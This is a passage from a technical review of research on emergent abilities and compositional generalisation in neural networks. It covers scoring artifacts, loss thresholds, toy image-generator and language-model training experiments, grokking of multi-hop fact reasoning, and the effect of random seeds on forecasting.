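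Wei and colleagues had already tried scores with partial credit. On three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer, the jump appeared under every available score, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with a reference answer. But scores with partial credit can still change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated one version of ROUGE and found that it drops sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. BLEU averages matches over runs of one to four words, so if errors are independent, it is roughly q^2.5. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 would lift it from 18% to 77%. This bends the curve much less than a 50-step exact match does, so BLEU can exaggerate a jump but is unlikely to produce a large one by itself.

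Sharp rises in multiple-choice scores need a different explanation, because the model gives only one answer per question and there is no chain of steps whose success rates multiply. The score on a single question flips from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the model's top choice. But on a test with thousands of questions of varying difficulty, the flips should occur at different model sizes and average out to a gradual rise. The total rises sharply only if many questions flip at about the same size.

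Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones, so lower is better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that this score can improve even if a model learns nothing about the questions. On a test with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75 without knowing any more. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge. Du and colleagues had to guess how the published LaMDA scores were scaled, but if they guessed correctly, only the largest model did better than an even split, which would restore the jump.

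Wei and colleagues saw a related effect. On six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, loss had already improved among smaller models whose ordinary scores were still close to guessing. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose substantially. Loss on the correct answer can therefore fall even when a model is no better at telling it from the wrong ones.

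### A threshold in loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. When they plotted scores against training loss, the results for all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

Scores improved from the start on eight of the tasks. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four are MMLU and C-Eval, which are sets of exam questions in English and Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The shared threshold is surprising because the tasks differ in language, subject and form of answer. The multiple-choice format cannot fully explain the delay on MMLU, since scores on RACE,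 a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the delay is due to the difficulty of the tasks.

On MMLU and C-Eval, two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score measured against an even split, showed no real progress above a loss of 2.2 and clear progress below it. This is the best evidence here against strict scoring as a complete explanation, although it shows a bend in the curve followed by a gradual climb, not a leap to a high score. The mathematics problems, which take several steps and earn credit only for the right final answer, were not scored continuously, so q^L could still explain their flat stretch.

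A forecaster could use such a threshold only after finding it. Du and colleagues warn that loss values depend on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so the 2.2 threshold does not apply to a model trained on other data. Even then, loss may not predict ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in later abilities when the data shifted.

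The survey gives two more examples of abrupt differences under continuous scores. In the first, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times, and the transition also appeared in the loss. This result concerns memorising facts, not combining them. In the second, Zhao and colleagues reset part of two open language models and retrained them from 80 seeds. As in their addition experiments, the runs fell into separate clusters. On MMLU, the clusters remained when the team measured loss per token, so strict scoring did not create them.

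Sun and Wang (2025) provide evidence on the other side. They analysed public results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. According to the survey, they found no sharp transition in performance as model size increased on any of the twelve. But the models came from many developers and differed in data and training. If each model family jumped at a different size, the average across families would still be smooth.

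### Successes too rare for an ordinary test

Researchers can look for hidden gradual progress more directly by keeping the strict score and measuring it more precisely. If a model solves a task once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of recording no successes. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each question until the model had succeeded once or twice, or had made about 100,000 attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives an estimate of even a very low success rate.

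The q^L formula makes a prediction that this method can check. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln P) = ln L + a · ln c − a · ln N

where P is the exact-match score, so a graph of ln(−ln P) against ln N should be a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found nearly straight lines on three tasks: writing short programs, working out dates and naming films from emoji. The lines were straight enough to predict the largest model's scores from the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues had labelled the film task emergent. At least at these sizes, its flat stretch concealed a regular improvement.

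Hu and colleagues also tested eight exercises in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. But on five of them, improvement sped up as models grew and departed from the scaling law, so a forecast based on the smaller models' rate of progress would have been too low. Wei and colleagues had classed this group of exercises as improving smoothly. How smooth a curve looked on an ordinary graph was therefore a poor guide to how well the scaling law would extrapolate, although the two papers used models of very different sizes.

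Strict scoring of chained steps cannot explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the scaling law, possibly at its own rate, the whole chain follows the law or improves more slowly, because the slowest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that growth speeds up when a faster-improving one takes over. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better than the simple law, but it has more constants to adjust, and each exercise had only 20 test questions. Hu and colleagues call their check of this idea superficial.

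Heavy sampling works as a warning system only if guessing almost never succeeds. This rules out multiple-choice tests, where even a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time. On three of the eight exercises, one or two of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts. Heavy sampling also extends the range of detectable model sizes only modestly. Under the formula with a = 0.5, a model with a success rate of one in 100,000 is about 25 times smaller than one that scores 10%, while ordinary testing that can detect a 1% success rate already covers a factor of four.

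### From a smooth score to a forecast

Partial credit is often the wrong measure of what a model can do for its user. Okawa and colleagues scored their generated images by multiplying the probabilities that shape, colour and size were each correct. If a model always gets the shape and size right and the colour wrong, the average of the three is 67% and the product is zero. The product is the better measure for someone who asked for a blue triangle and received a red one. All-or-nothing scoring also suits a computer program that must run or a cyberattack that must get through every stage. For such tasks, a steep rise in the exact-match score reflects a real change in what the model can accomplish, even if every step improved gradually. Hu and colleagues similarly object to substitute scores because a smoother score does not explain the sudden increase in the one people care about.

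A forecaster who tracks a smooth score must eventually convert it back into the strict one, and the conversion magnifies small errors. Suppose past models suggest that the next one will get each step right with a probability between 0.97 and 0.99. Over 50 independent steps, the exact-match score could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If the model's mistakes cluster, it could be higher still. Loss is even harder to convert, because no one can tell what accuracy a given loss corresponds to without measuring actual successes.

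Wei and colleagues picked their six tasks because LaMDA had jumped on them, so hindsight is also a problem here, as it was with Nanda and colleagues' measurements of grokking. Testing whether falling loss is a usable warning would also require checking the 45 tasks on which every model was still guessing. If loss was falling on those too, anyone relying on it would have predicted dozens of jumps that had not happened. Wei and colleagues concluded that their analysis gave no straightforward way to predict the jumps.

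Reanalysis can show whether a flat curve hid gradual improvement, as the curves for GPT-3's arithmetic and Hu and colleagues' film task did. But only a forecast made before the larger model exists, with the score and the rule for converting it already fixed, can show whether anyone could have predicted when the rise would come.

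## Training experiments on image generators

Outsiders rarely know which combinations were in a released model's training data, and changing how they score the model doesn't solve this problem. Researchers avoid it by training small image generators on pictures drawn by a program, which lets them decide which combinations to leave out, how often each concept appears and how strongly two colours contrast. They can also test every checkpoint, repeat a run from several seeds and score the pictures with simple classifiers.

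Most of these experiments use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. In commercial systems, a text prompt guides the process, so a failure may come from the component that processes the text. Okawa and colleagues ruled this out by giving their models a short string of digits instead of a prompt, with one digit for each concept.

### Shapes, colours and sizes

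The main experiment used three concepts with two values each: shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The 5,000 training images covered four of the eight possible classes: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Three of the remaining classes were at distance 1, meaning they differed from the nearest training class in one concept, and the fourth, small blue triangles, was at distance 2.

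Okawa and colleagues scored each class by multiplying three probabilities, which they got from probes, simple classifiers they had trained to recognise shape, colour or size. During each epoch (one pass through the training images), they generated 50 pictures per class.

The model drew roughly correct shapes and sizes by epoch 4 but coloured nearly everything red until about epoch 10. Around epoch 20 it began to produce blue in the distance-1 classes, and around epoch 40 it suddenly produced small blue triangles. When the researchers added black or white backgrounds as a fourth concept, the model again succeeded on the classes in order of distance.

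Colour was the last part of the small blue triangle that the model learned to get right. The average of the probabilities of correct shape, size and colour rose smoothly, while their product stayed low and then rose sharply. Okawa and colleagues took this as support for their multiplicative hypothesis, but the results fit it only loosely. Once shape and size are nearly always right, the product almost equals the probability of correct colour, so its late rise mostly reflects the late rise in colour accuracy. The model could also colour other unfamiliar shapes blue some 20 epochs before it could do so for the small triangle. In their toy model, by contrast, once the network has learned a part, it can immediately use it in every combination. A forecaster who had tested colour on the easier combinations would have expected the small blue triangle too early.

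Okawa and colleagues correctly describe blue as underrepresented. But if the four training classes were equally common, triangles and small shapes were just as rare, so rarity alone can't explain why colour came last.

In a separate test, the researchers varied the number of images in one training class from 0 to 300. About 10 images of large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change colours. It learned to change shapes only after the number of images of large red triangles passed a threshold. In both cases, the model needed more examples for unseen combinations than for familiar ones. The researchers suggest that developers may be able to keep a model from learning a harmful concept without removing every example, as long as the number left is below the threshold.

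Another training set produced a failure that further training did not fix. It contained large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles, so every small shape was a triangle. The model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. The error remained when the researchers added large blue triangles and continued training, even at the original learning rate. Adding small circles instead made the model lose combinations it had already learned. As with Rydel's networks, the training data fit more than one rule.

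The order of learning partly carried over to CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the concepts. The models generally learned distance-1 combinations before distance-2 ones, but they learned one distance-1 combination even before the training classes. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the data. Some classes had not reached full accuracy when training ended. The researchers compare their models to the mice and fruit flies that neuroscientists use to form hypotheses about larger brains, and warn against applying the results directly to large generative models.

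### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model may become able to draw the right picture some epochs before it first does so. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) distinguished the two moments by testing the same checkpoints in several ways. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and tested them on small blue circles.

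They also varied the concept signal, their term for how much a picture changes when one concept changes. The models learned colour sooner when the contrast between red and blue was stronger, and size sooner when the difference in size was larger. This offers an explanation other than rarity for why blue appeared late in the earlier experiment.

At first, a model asked for a small blue circle drew something close to one of its training classes. If colour had the stronger signal, for example, the circle tended to be blue but too large. Later the output changed direction and headed towards the correct combination. Park and colleagues suspected that the model had gained the ability at this turn, although ordinary prompts still gave the wrong picture. They tested the idea on five runs with two interventions:

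- They added the component for "blue" or "small" to the model's internal representation of the request, or subtracted the component for its opposite.
- They exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance from a red-green-blue mix of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

With ordinary prompts, some runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps and the others never did. With either intervention, all five runs succeeded from about step 6,000.

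Pushing the model towards blue failed at earlier checkpoints, so the model must have changed in some way by step 6,000, even if the push helps it produce the right image. In a third test, Park and colleagues took the component that processes the prompt from a successful finished model and put it into earlier checkpoints of the same run. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions. The remaining training had apparently connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

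Incomplete labels can lengthen the delay between a model gaining an ability and showing it in response to ordinary prompts. In one experiment, the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the prompts for red triangles and then asked for a blue triangle. The models reached full accuracy after about 1,000 steps when given an exaggerated prompt, but three of five runs were still failing with an ordinary prompt after 2,000. On CelebA, models never learned to draw women with hats from ordinary prompts in 2 million steps, but intervening on the models' internals began to produce these images at around 500,000.

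A single run can therefore have two jumps, one when the model gains the ability and another when the ability appears under ordinary prompts. The model gained the ability at nearly the same point in all five runs, but when it appeared under ordinary prompts varied, and in some runs it never did. Language models show similar variation under ordinary tests. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, models trained with different seeds learned the same task at different points, and some of the smaller models never learned it. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) adds evidence from coloured digits and faces, where recombining concepts already present in a trained model gave better pictures of unseen combinations than plain queries did.

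Okawa and colleagues measured their threshold with ordinary prompts, so a model below it might still have an ability that someone could bring out in another way. This weakens the suggestion that developers could leave a few harmful examples in the training data.

Park and colleagues found that the change inside the model was sudden too, whereas the networks Nanda and colleagues studied built up their mechanism gradually. Testing with interventions would have given about 2,000 steps of warning before the ordinary score rose, but no warning of the internal change. Like Nanda and colleagues, they knew what to look for.

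### Curves that go down before they go up

Extrapolation is even harder if progress can reverse. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) predicted such reversals from a simplified task in which a network must return its input unchanged. The input has one coordinate for each concept. The network trains on clusters of points, each cluster with one concept switched on, and is tested on a point with all of them on.

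A one-layer network that starts near zero makes steady progress. Its output for concept k after training time t is approximately

output = μ · (1 − e^(−a·t)), with a = σ² + μ²/s

where μ is the strength of the concept's signal, σ is the spread of its training examples and s is the number of concepts. With two concepts of strength 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.05, the rates are about 0.5 and 2. The stronger concept therefore reaches 90% of its final value in a quarter of the time.

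In two-layer networks, the error on an unseen combination of concepts can fall, rise and then fall again. Each concept has its own connection from input to output, and cross-connections link different concepts. All of these connections start tiny and grow. Some cross-connections push the output towards the right answer for the unseen combination, so the error falls at first. Then the strongest concept's own connection becomes large enough for training to suppress its cross-connections. The output moves back towards a training cluster and the error rises, until the next concept's own connection has grown and the error falls again. If a concept's own connection is suppressed too strongly before it can grow, the network never learns the combination.

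Yang and colleagues checked the prediction in a diffusion model trained on the sizes and colours of circles. Its error on small blue circles fell, rose and fell again. In their simplified networks, this reversal was strongest when the data had few dimensions, while with 64 dimensions progress slowed without reversing. Large models work with far more dimensions, so this reversal may be mild in them. Where it occurs, forecasters who extrapolate from the first improvement will expect success too early, and those who look only at the rising error may conclude that the model will never succeed.

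Counting can get worse with more training or more data. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw between one and ten spheres. With 10,000 training images, accuracy peaked early and then declined, starting with the largest numbers, even though the training loss kept falling smoothly. Accuracy was almost perfect with 2,000 images, which the model could memorise, much worse with 10,000 or 50,000, and better again with 100,000. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large pretrained image generator, its counting got worse while its placement of objects improved, and the loss fell in both cases.

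### How many combinations a model needs to see

Later work on compositional generalisation puts less weight than the shape experiments on how long a model trains, and more on what its training data contain. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied image classifiers, which name the concepts in a picture instead of drawing them. They used two concepts with three values each, and trained on six of the nine combinations. Accuracy was close to 100% on those six, but on the three unseen ones it fell by 27 to 95%, depending on the data set and concept. These figures are generous to the classifiers, because the researchers picked the checkpoint that did best on the test.

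Quadrupling the number of images barely helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% lower, so quantity clearly did not make up for the lack of diversity. But this test was an extreme case because each value appeared with only one partner. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the network cannot learn from any number of pictures whether "red" refers to the color or the shape.

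Accuracy on unseen combinations rose steadily as Uselis and colleagues trained networks on a larger share of the possible combinations. Below about 10%, the networks relied on misleading shortcuts. Between 25% and 75%, their internal representations contained the information needed to identify each concept, but accuracy was only 60–80%. Above 75%, accuracy exceeded 90% on most data sets, and the representations had become nearly additive. Additive means that the representation of a blue triangle equals that of a blue circle plus that of a red triangle minus that of a red circle. The researchers proved that if the representation is exactly additive and the concept values are sufficiently independent within it, two combinations per value are enough to classify the rest. However, their networks developed this structure only after training on most of the combinations.

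*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared diversity and quantity more fairly on image generators. The study fixed the total number of training images at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 and varied how many combinations of colour and shape they covered. Covering more combinations raised accuracy on those missing from the training images, even though it left fewer images of each combination. Adding images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain.

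How fast accuracy rose depended on the pair of skills. These are averages over six seeds for combinations left out of training:

| Skills combined | Skill scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | Size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
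| Shape and count | Count | 70% | 84% | 46% |

The ability to combine count with colour seems to appear abruptly, while the ability to combine shape with position seems to improve steadily. Three levels of coverage are too few to confirm either pattern, especially since the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 42 percentage points. In the last row, many pictures failed because the objects touched and the scoring program counted them as one.

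The random seed also affected results on a task that didn't involve combining concepts. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models to draw arrows at angles between 45° and 315°, then asked them to draw the remaining angles. Four drew all of them accurately, three made moderate errors and three failed badly near 0°. A model with about 14 times as many parameters did no better on average.

They also tested whether skills fail independently, as the independence baseline assumes. In a model trained on four skills, asking for an unfamiliar size left position, shape and colour fully accurate. Asking for an unfamiliar position cut shape accuracy from 100% to 32% and size accuracy to 80%, even though the requested shapes and sizes were familiar, but did not affect colour. Independence is therefore a reasonable approximation for only some skills.

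Jeong and colleagues argue that training on single objects with continuous colours, as Okawa and colleagues did, gives a model unusually dense coverage of the possible combinations. Their own scenes had several objects and ten separate values per concept. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as they left more combinations out of the training data, even with 100,000 images. The models were most robust at matching colours to objects and least robust at spatial relations. When asked for pairs of everyday objects that had never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one of the two.

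### The training objective

Some models may never learn to combine concepts well, however long they train. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared DiT, a diffusion model that predicts continuous numbers, with MaskGIT, which fills in hidden parts of a picture by choosing from a fixed list of codes. The comparison used the same shapes as Okawa and colleagues. DiT learned the unseen combinations, including those at distance 2, but MaskGIT struggled with them.

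The two designs differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed one feature at a time. A model that filled in hidden parts but predicted continuous numbers combined concepts well, which ruled out masking as the cause of MaskGIT's weakness. Replacing MaskGIT's choice among codes with a continuous probability distribution brought most of the improvement, and switching from that to diffusion added less. The researchers then gave MaskGIT an additional continuous objective, predicting its own internal representations of the hidden parts, and this recovered some of the missing ability. They can only speculate about why continuous objectives help.

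The same advantage appeared in driving videos with unseen combinations of time of day and turning direction, although both kinds of model had modest accuracy there. Leaving out each label 10% of the time, or replacing exact values with coarse categories, made DiT fail on some unseen combinations.

In one comparison, they trained DiT on pictures compressed with either a continuous encoder or a discrete one, which used a fixed list of codes. The finished models combined concepts about equally well, but the ability grew gradually with the continuous encoder and emerged more abruptly with the discrete one. Neither the task nor the final ability can explain this difference, since both models had the same task and ended up with about the same ability. A forecaster who knew only what the model would eventually be able to do could not have predicted whether the ability would emerge gradually or abruptly.

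### From causes to dates

The researchers change one factor and hold the rest fixed, so these experiments can establish causes, which comparisons of released models cannot do. Stronger colour contrast made the models learn colour sooner, and wider coverage improved their success on missing combinations. These results are good evidence that the same factors could matter in larger models, but they don't show how much each one matters there, because large models train on many overlapping concepts at once.

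Dates transfer much less well. Park and colleagues could bring out the hidden ability after about 6,000 steps with coloured circles and about 500,000 with hats on faces, a difference of about 80 times within one research group using the same general method. Contrast, coverage, labels, encoder and seed can also change the timing. A forecaster would need to know all of these for a commercial model, and how their effects combine, to convert epoch 40 of a shapes experiment into a date for that model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes linking small-scale mechanisms to the behaviour of larger models as a long-term hope.

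*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) makes an uncontrolled comparison of checkpoints from BAGEL, a larger model that both interprets and generates images. BAGEL reached 85% of its peak score for interpreting images after 0.18 trillion training tokens, for generating them after 0.68 trillion, for simple editing after 2.64 trillion and for editing that requires reasoning after 3.61 trillion. The loss curves gave no explicit sign of the new abilities. *Skywork UniPic* (2025) reports that editing also appeared late in another model, becoming evident only in the last two of four training stages.

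This order fits the idea that combinations come after their parts, since editing requires both interpreting and generating images. The timing is harder to interpret. BAGEL's score for editing with reasoning rose from 15 to 45 after about 3 trillion tokens, but its developers had raised the image resolution at that point and increased the share of training data that mixes images with text. Either change could have contributed. The 85% mark also depends on when training stopped. If the developers had trained BAGEL for longer and its score had kept rising, it would have reached 85% of its peak later.

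## Training experiments on language models

Researchers have run the same kind of controlled experiment on small language models, with invented facts in place of coloured shapes. The simplest combination joins two facts. For example, a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to give the birth year of Barack's wife. In most experiments on facts, the model must answer immediately, without first writing down "Michelle", so any joining has to happen inside the network.

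### Joining two facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained networks from scratch on 2,000 made-up entities with 20 facts about each. The training set contained all 40,000 facts, plus two-step questions built from 95% of them, with about seven questions per fact. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly, but it had never got more than 9.2% of new questions right, even those built from facts it had practised combining. Its accuracy on these new questions kept rising and was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Wang and colleagues call this late rise grokking, although it took hundreds of thousands of steps and so was not sudden. On questions that joined two facts from the remaining 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after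 2 million steps.

The length of the delay depended on the mix of data. With 18 two-step questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished learning the training set, so the flat stretch disappeared. Adding entities at a constant ratio did not change the pattern. Larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in a network whose eight layers process a question in sequence. They translated the network's internal state at each layer into the word it most resembled, and swapped parts of that state between questions to see which swaps changed the answer. The lower layers looked up the first fact and stored the intermediate entity ("Michelle") about halfway up. The upper layers then used it to look up the second fact. The intermediate entity was already present when grokking began, and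 the second lookup grew stronger afterwards.

This two-step mechanism needs two copies of many facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, but it still requires less storage than memorising every answer. At seven questions per fact, it needs to store at most 80,000 items, while memorising everything would take more than 300,000. Training included a penalty on large parameter values, which favours solutions that store less, and grokking happened sooner when the penalty was stronger.

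The need for two copies also explains the failure on the remaining 5%. Those facts never appeared as the second step of a training question, so training did not lead the network to store them in the upper layers. The network could work out that the wife was Michelle but could not look up her birth year in the upper layers, where the second step takes place. When the task was to compare two people's ages, the network looked up both facts side by side in the lower layers, and it succeeded even with facts it had never combined in training. Whether a model can combine two facts it knows therefore depends on which layers have to look them up.

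Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately and found that a fact learned only in isolation could eventually serve as the first step, but never as the second. Networks learned to use a fact as the second step sooner if it had appeared in that role more often. Ye and colleagues could also read the intermediate entity from the network's internal state 92% of the time while the network was still only memorising, so treating this as a sign that it could combine facts would have been premature. A better indicator was whether the network represented the same intermediate entity similarly across different questions.

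One remedy is to use the same parameters at every layer, so that a single copy of a fact can serve both steps. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on similar data. The networks learned the training questions in about 100,000 steps but took about a million to answer reliably on facts they had not practised combining. When the researchers added questions that used those facts in both positions, the networks succeeded within 300,000 steps and followed the same internal route. They conclude that the route forms early and that grokking gradually connects more facts to it.

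A different mechanism can produce a similar learning curve. When He and colleagues added questions that used the unpractised facts only as the second step, accuracy again rose late, but the network no longer found the intermediate entity before answering. It later failed to combine newly taught facts with old ones. Even the networks that did find the intermediate entity could use a new fact immediately only as the first step.

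Some networks learn to join facts much more abruptly. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) describes work by Guo and colleagues in which a three-layer network jumped from guessing to perfect accuracy on two-step questions. The paper also cites evidence that a model can avoid learning each fact twice if it writes out the intermediate step. The experiments on silent reasoning therefore probably understate what a model can do when it writes out its steps.

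### Longer chains

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the task to questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" with up to four steps. Each step could use any of 20 relations. Two-step questions needed no more than 20,000 training examples for an accuracy of 99.9%. For longer chains, the same small network needed far more:

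| Training questions | Accuracy on three steps | Accuracy on four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | (more than exist) | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | (more than exist) | 100% |

Each extra step in a chain multiplied the data requirement by about ten, even though the facts stayed the same and the network did not need more data to learn them. In Okawa and colleagues' toy model, by contrast, multiplying the number of parts by ten only added a fixed delay. Yao and colleagues attributed the growing data requirement to the number of possible sequences of relations. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough to learn four-step chains. Teaching short chains before long ones also reduced the amount of data needed, but the requirement still grew with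 chain length.

The table shows two very steep rises, each within a doubling of the data. They are averages over three seeds, so a single lucky run cannot explain them. But Yao and colleagues trained for at most 40,000 steps, while Wang and colleagues' networks kept improving for several hundred thousand. Some of the networks that failed might have succeeded with more training, which would lower the data threshold.

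### Scale and variety

Experiments in simpler settings have given clearer evidence on whether larger networks are better at combining what they know. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) mostly used plain feed-forward networks, which are a component of language models. Each artificial task was built by adding together a few modules from a fixed set, for example three out of 16, and many of the combinations were kept out of training. With enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on the held-out combinations. The number of training tasks needed for near-perfect results also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

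These results are based on a continuous score, so strict scoring could not have created or hidden a jump. But Redhardt and colleagues compared finished networks, so the results do not show whether each network improved gradually during training.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can handle all the combinations with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, while memorising the tasks would take exponentially more. This resembles Wang and colleagues' argument that a general mechanism is more efficient, but Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

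Redhardt and colleagues scaled up their data by adding different combinations, so their finding need not conflict with that of Uselis and colleagues, whose image classifiers gained little from more pictures of the same combinations. Coverage also mattered for Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks did worse if a few modules were rare in training, or if one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. In the second case, several rules fit all the training data, as with Rydel's unconnected groups of objects, and making the network larger provides no information about which is right.

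Inside language models, the changes that accompany composition can be gradual. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar and measured how strongly each layer's attention depended on grammatical structure. This score rose quickly during the first 5,000 steps, levelled off until about step 15,000, and then changed slowly while the models learned to handle new combinations of rules. In models that predict the next token, the average score fell slightly during this last stage, so a higher score would have been a poor sign that composition was about to improve. Liu suggests that the specialisation may be necessary for composition, but the evidence is a correlation in time, and the paper reports specialisation scores where accuracy would be more useful.

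Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, tested whether existing models fail at finding pieces of information or at combining them. The models read documents about fictional people and had to work out a target, such as a relative's name followed by a birth year, whose two pieces appeared in different places. Meta's LLaMA-3, with 8 billion parameters, identified 92% of the relevant pieces and solved 80% of the puzzles. The older LLaMA-2, with 13 billion, identified 82% but solved only 20%. For both results, the model played three roles in turn: extracting facts, forming hypotheses and producing guesses.

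If each puzzle needed two pieces and the models found each piece independently, LLaMA-3 would solve 85% of the puzzles and LLaMA-2 would solve 67%. If each puzzle needed four pieces, they would solve 73% and 45%. LLaMA-3 did about as well as expected under these assumptions, and LLaMA-2 did much worse. There were only 15 such puzzles per model, but the gap for LLaMA-2 is too large to be noise alone.

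Steele and Katz estimate that the ability starts to improve rapidly at around 50 billion parameters, and call this highly speculative. The estimate depends on one data point from earlier literature, and they fitted a curve with four adjustable constants to only a handful of models.

### Chance

Even with the same data and size, one training run may learn to combine and another may not. The addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed that the share of successful runs can rise gradually while single runs appear to jump. An invented example shows how. Suppose a run that learns a skill scores 90% and a run that fails scores 5%, and the chance of success depends on model size as follows:

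| Relative model size | Runs that succeed | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% |
| 16 | 80% | 73% |
| 32 | 95% | 86% |

The average score rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model per size will see only scores of 5% and 90%. The developer's graph has a 55% chance of showing one clean jump, most likely between sizes 4 and 8 but possibly at any of the five steps. It has a 44% chance of showing the score fall at least once from one size to the next.

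Suppose the developer has trained only the three smallest models and wants to forecast the rest. There is a 46% chance that all three have failed. The skill would then seem completely absent, even though 40% of runs at size 4 would succeed. With ten runs at each of those three sizes, the chance of seeing no success drops to about 1 in 2,600.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. Other sentences in the training data gave indirect evidence for one rule or the other. The 80 runs clustered around 70% accuracy with three layers, but with six layers most scored 100% and a few scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule consistently, but chance still influenced which one. When the researchers varied the data instead of the number of layers, the average over all 80 runs rose abruptly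 from near zero to about 80% once a tenth of the sentences supported the correct rule. Averaging over runs with different random seeds therefore does not always turn a jump into a smooth curve.

On a counting task, average accuracy fell as models grew within some size ranges, because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large commercial model, so it matters whether random variation between training runs is smaller in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later in training, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smaller ones never did. This suggests that large models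 vary less overall. But convergence was weaker for rare words than for common ones, and the same may be true of unusual combinations of skills.

Some sudden changes also arrive on schedule whatever the seed. An induction head is a small mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits the number of training updates before this mechanism appears with

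U = e^α · B^β · C^γ

where B is the number of sequences per update and C is their length. The fitted exponents are about −0.47 and −0.59, so doubling the length of the sequences brings the mechanism forward by about a third. Across three seeds, the typical variation in timing was between about 2% and 16%. An induction head is far simpler than most combinations of skills, but a change inside a model can evidently be both abrupt and predictable.

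### Reinforcement learning

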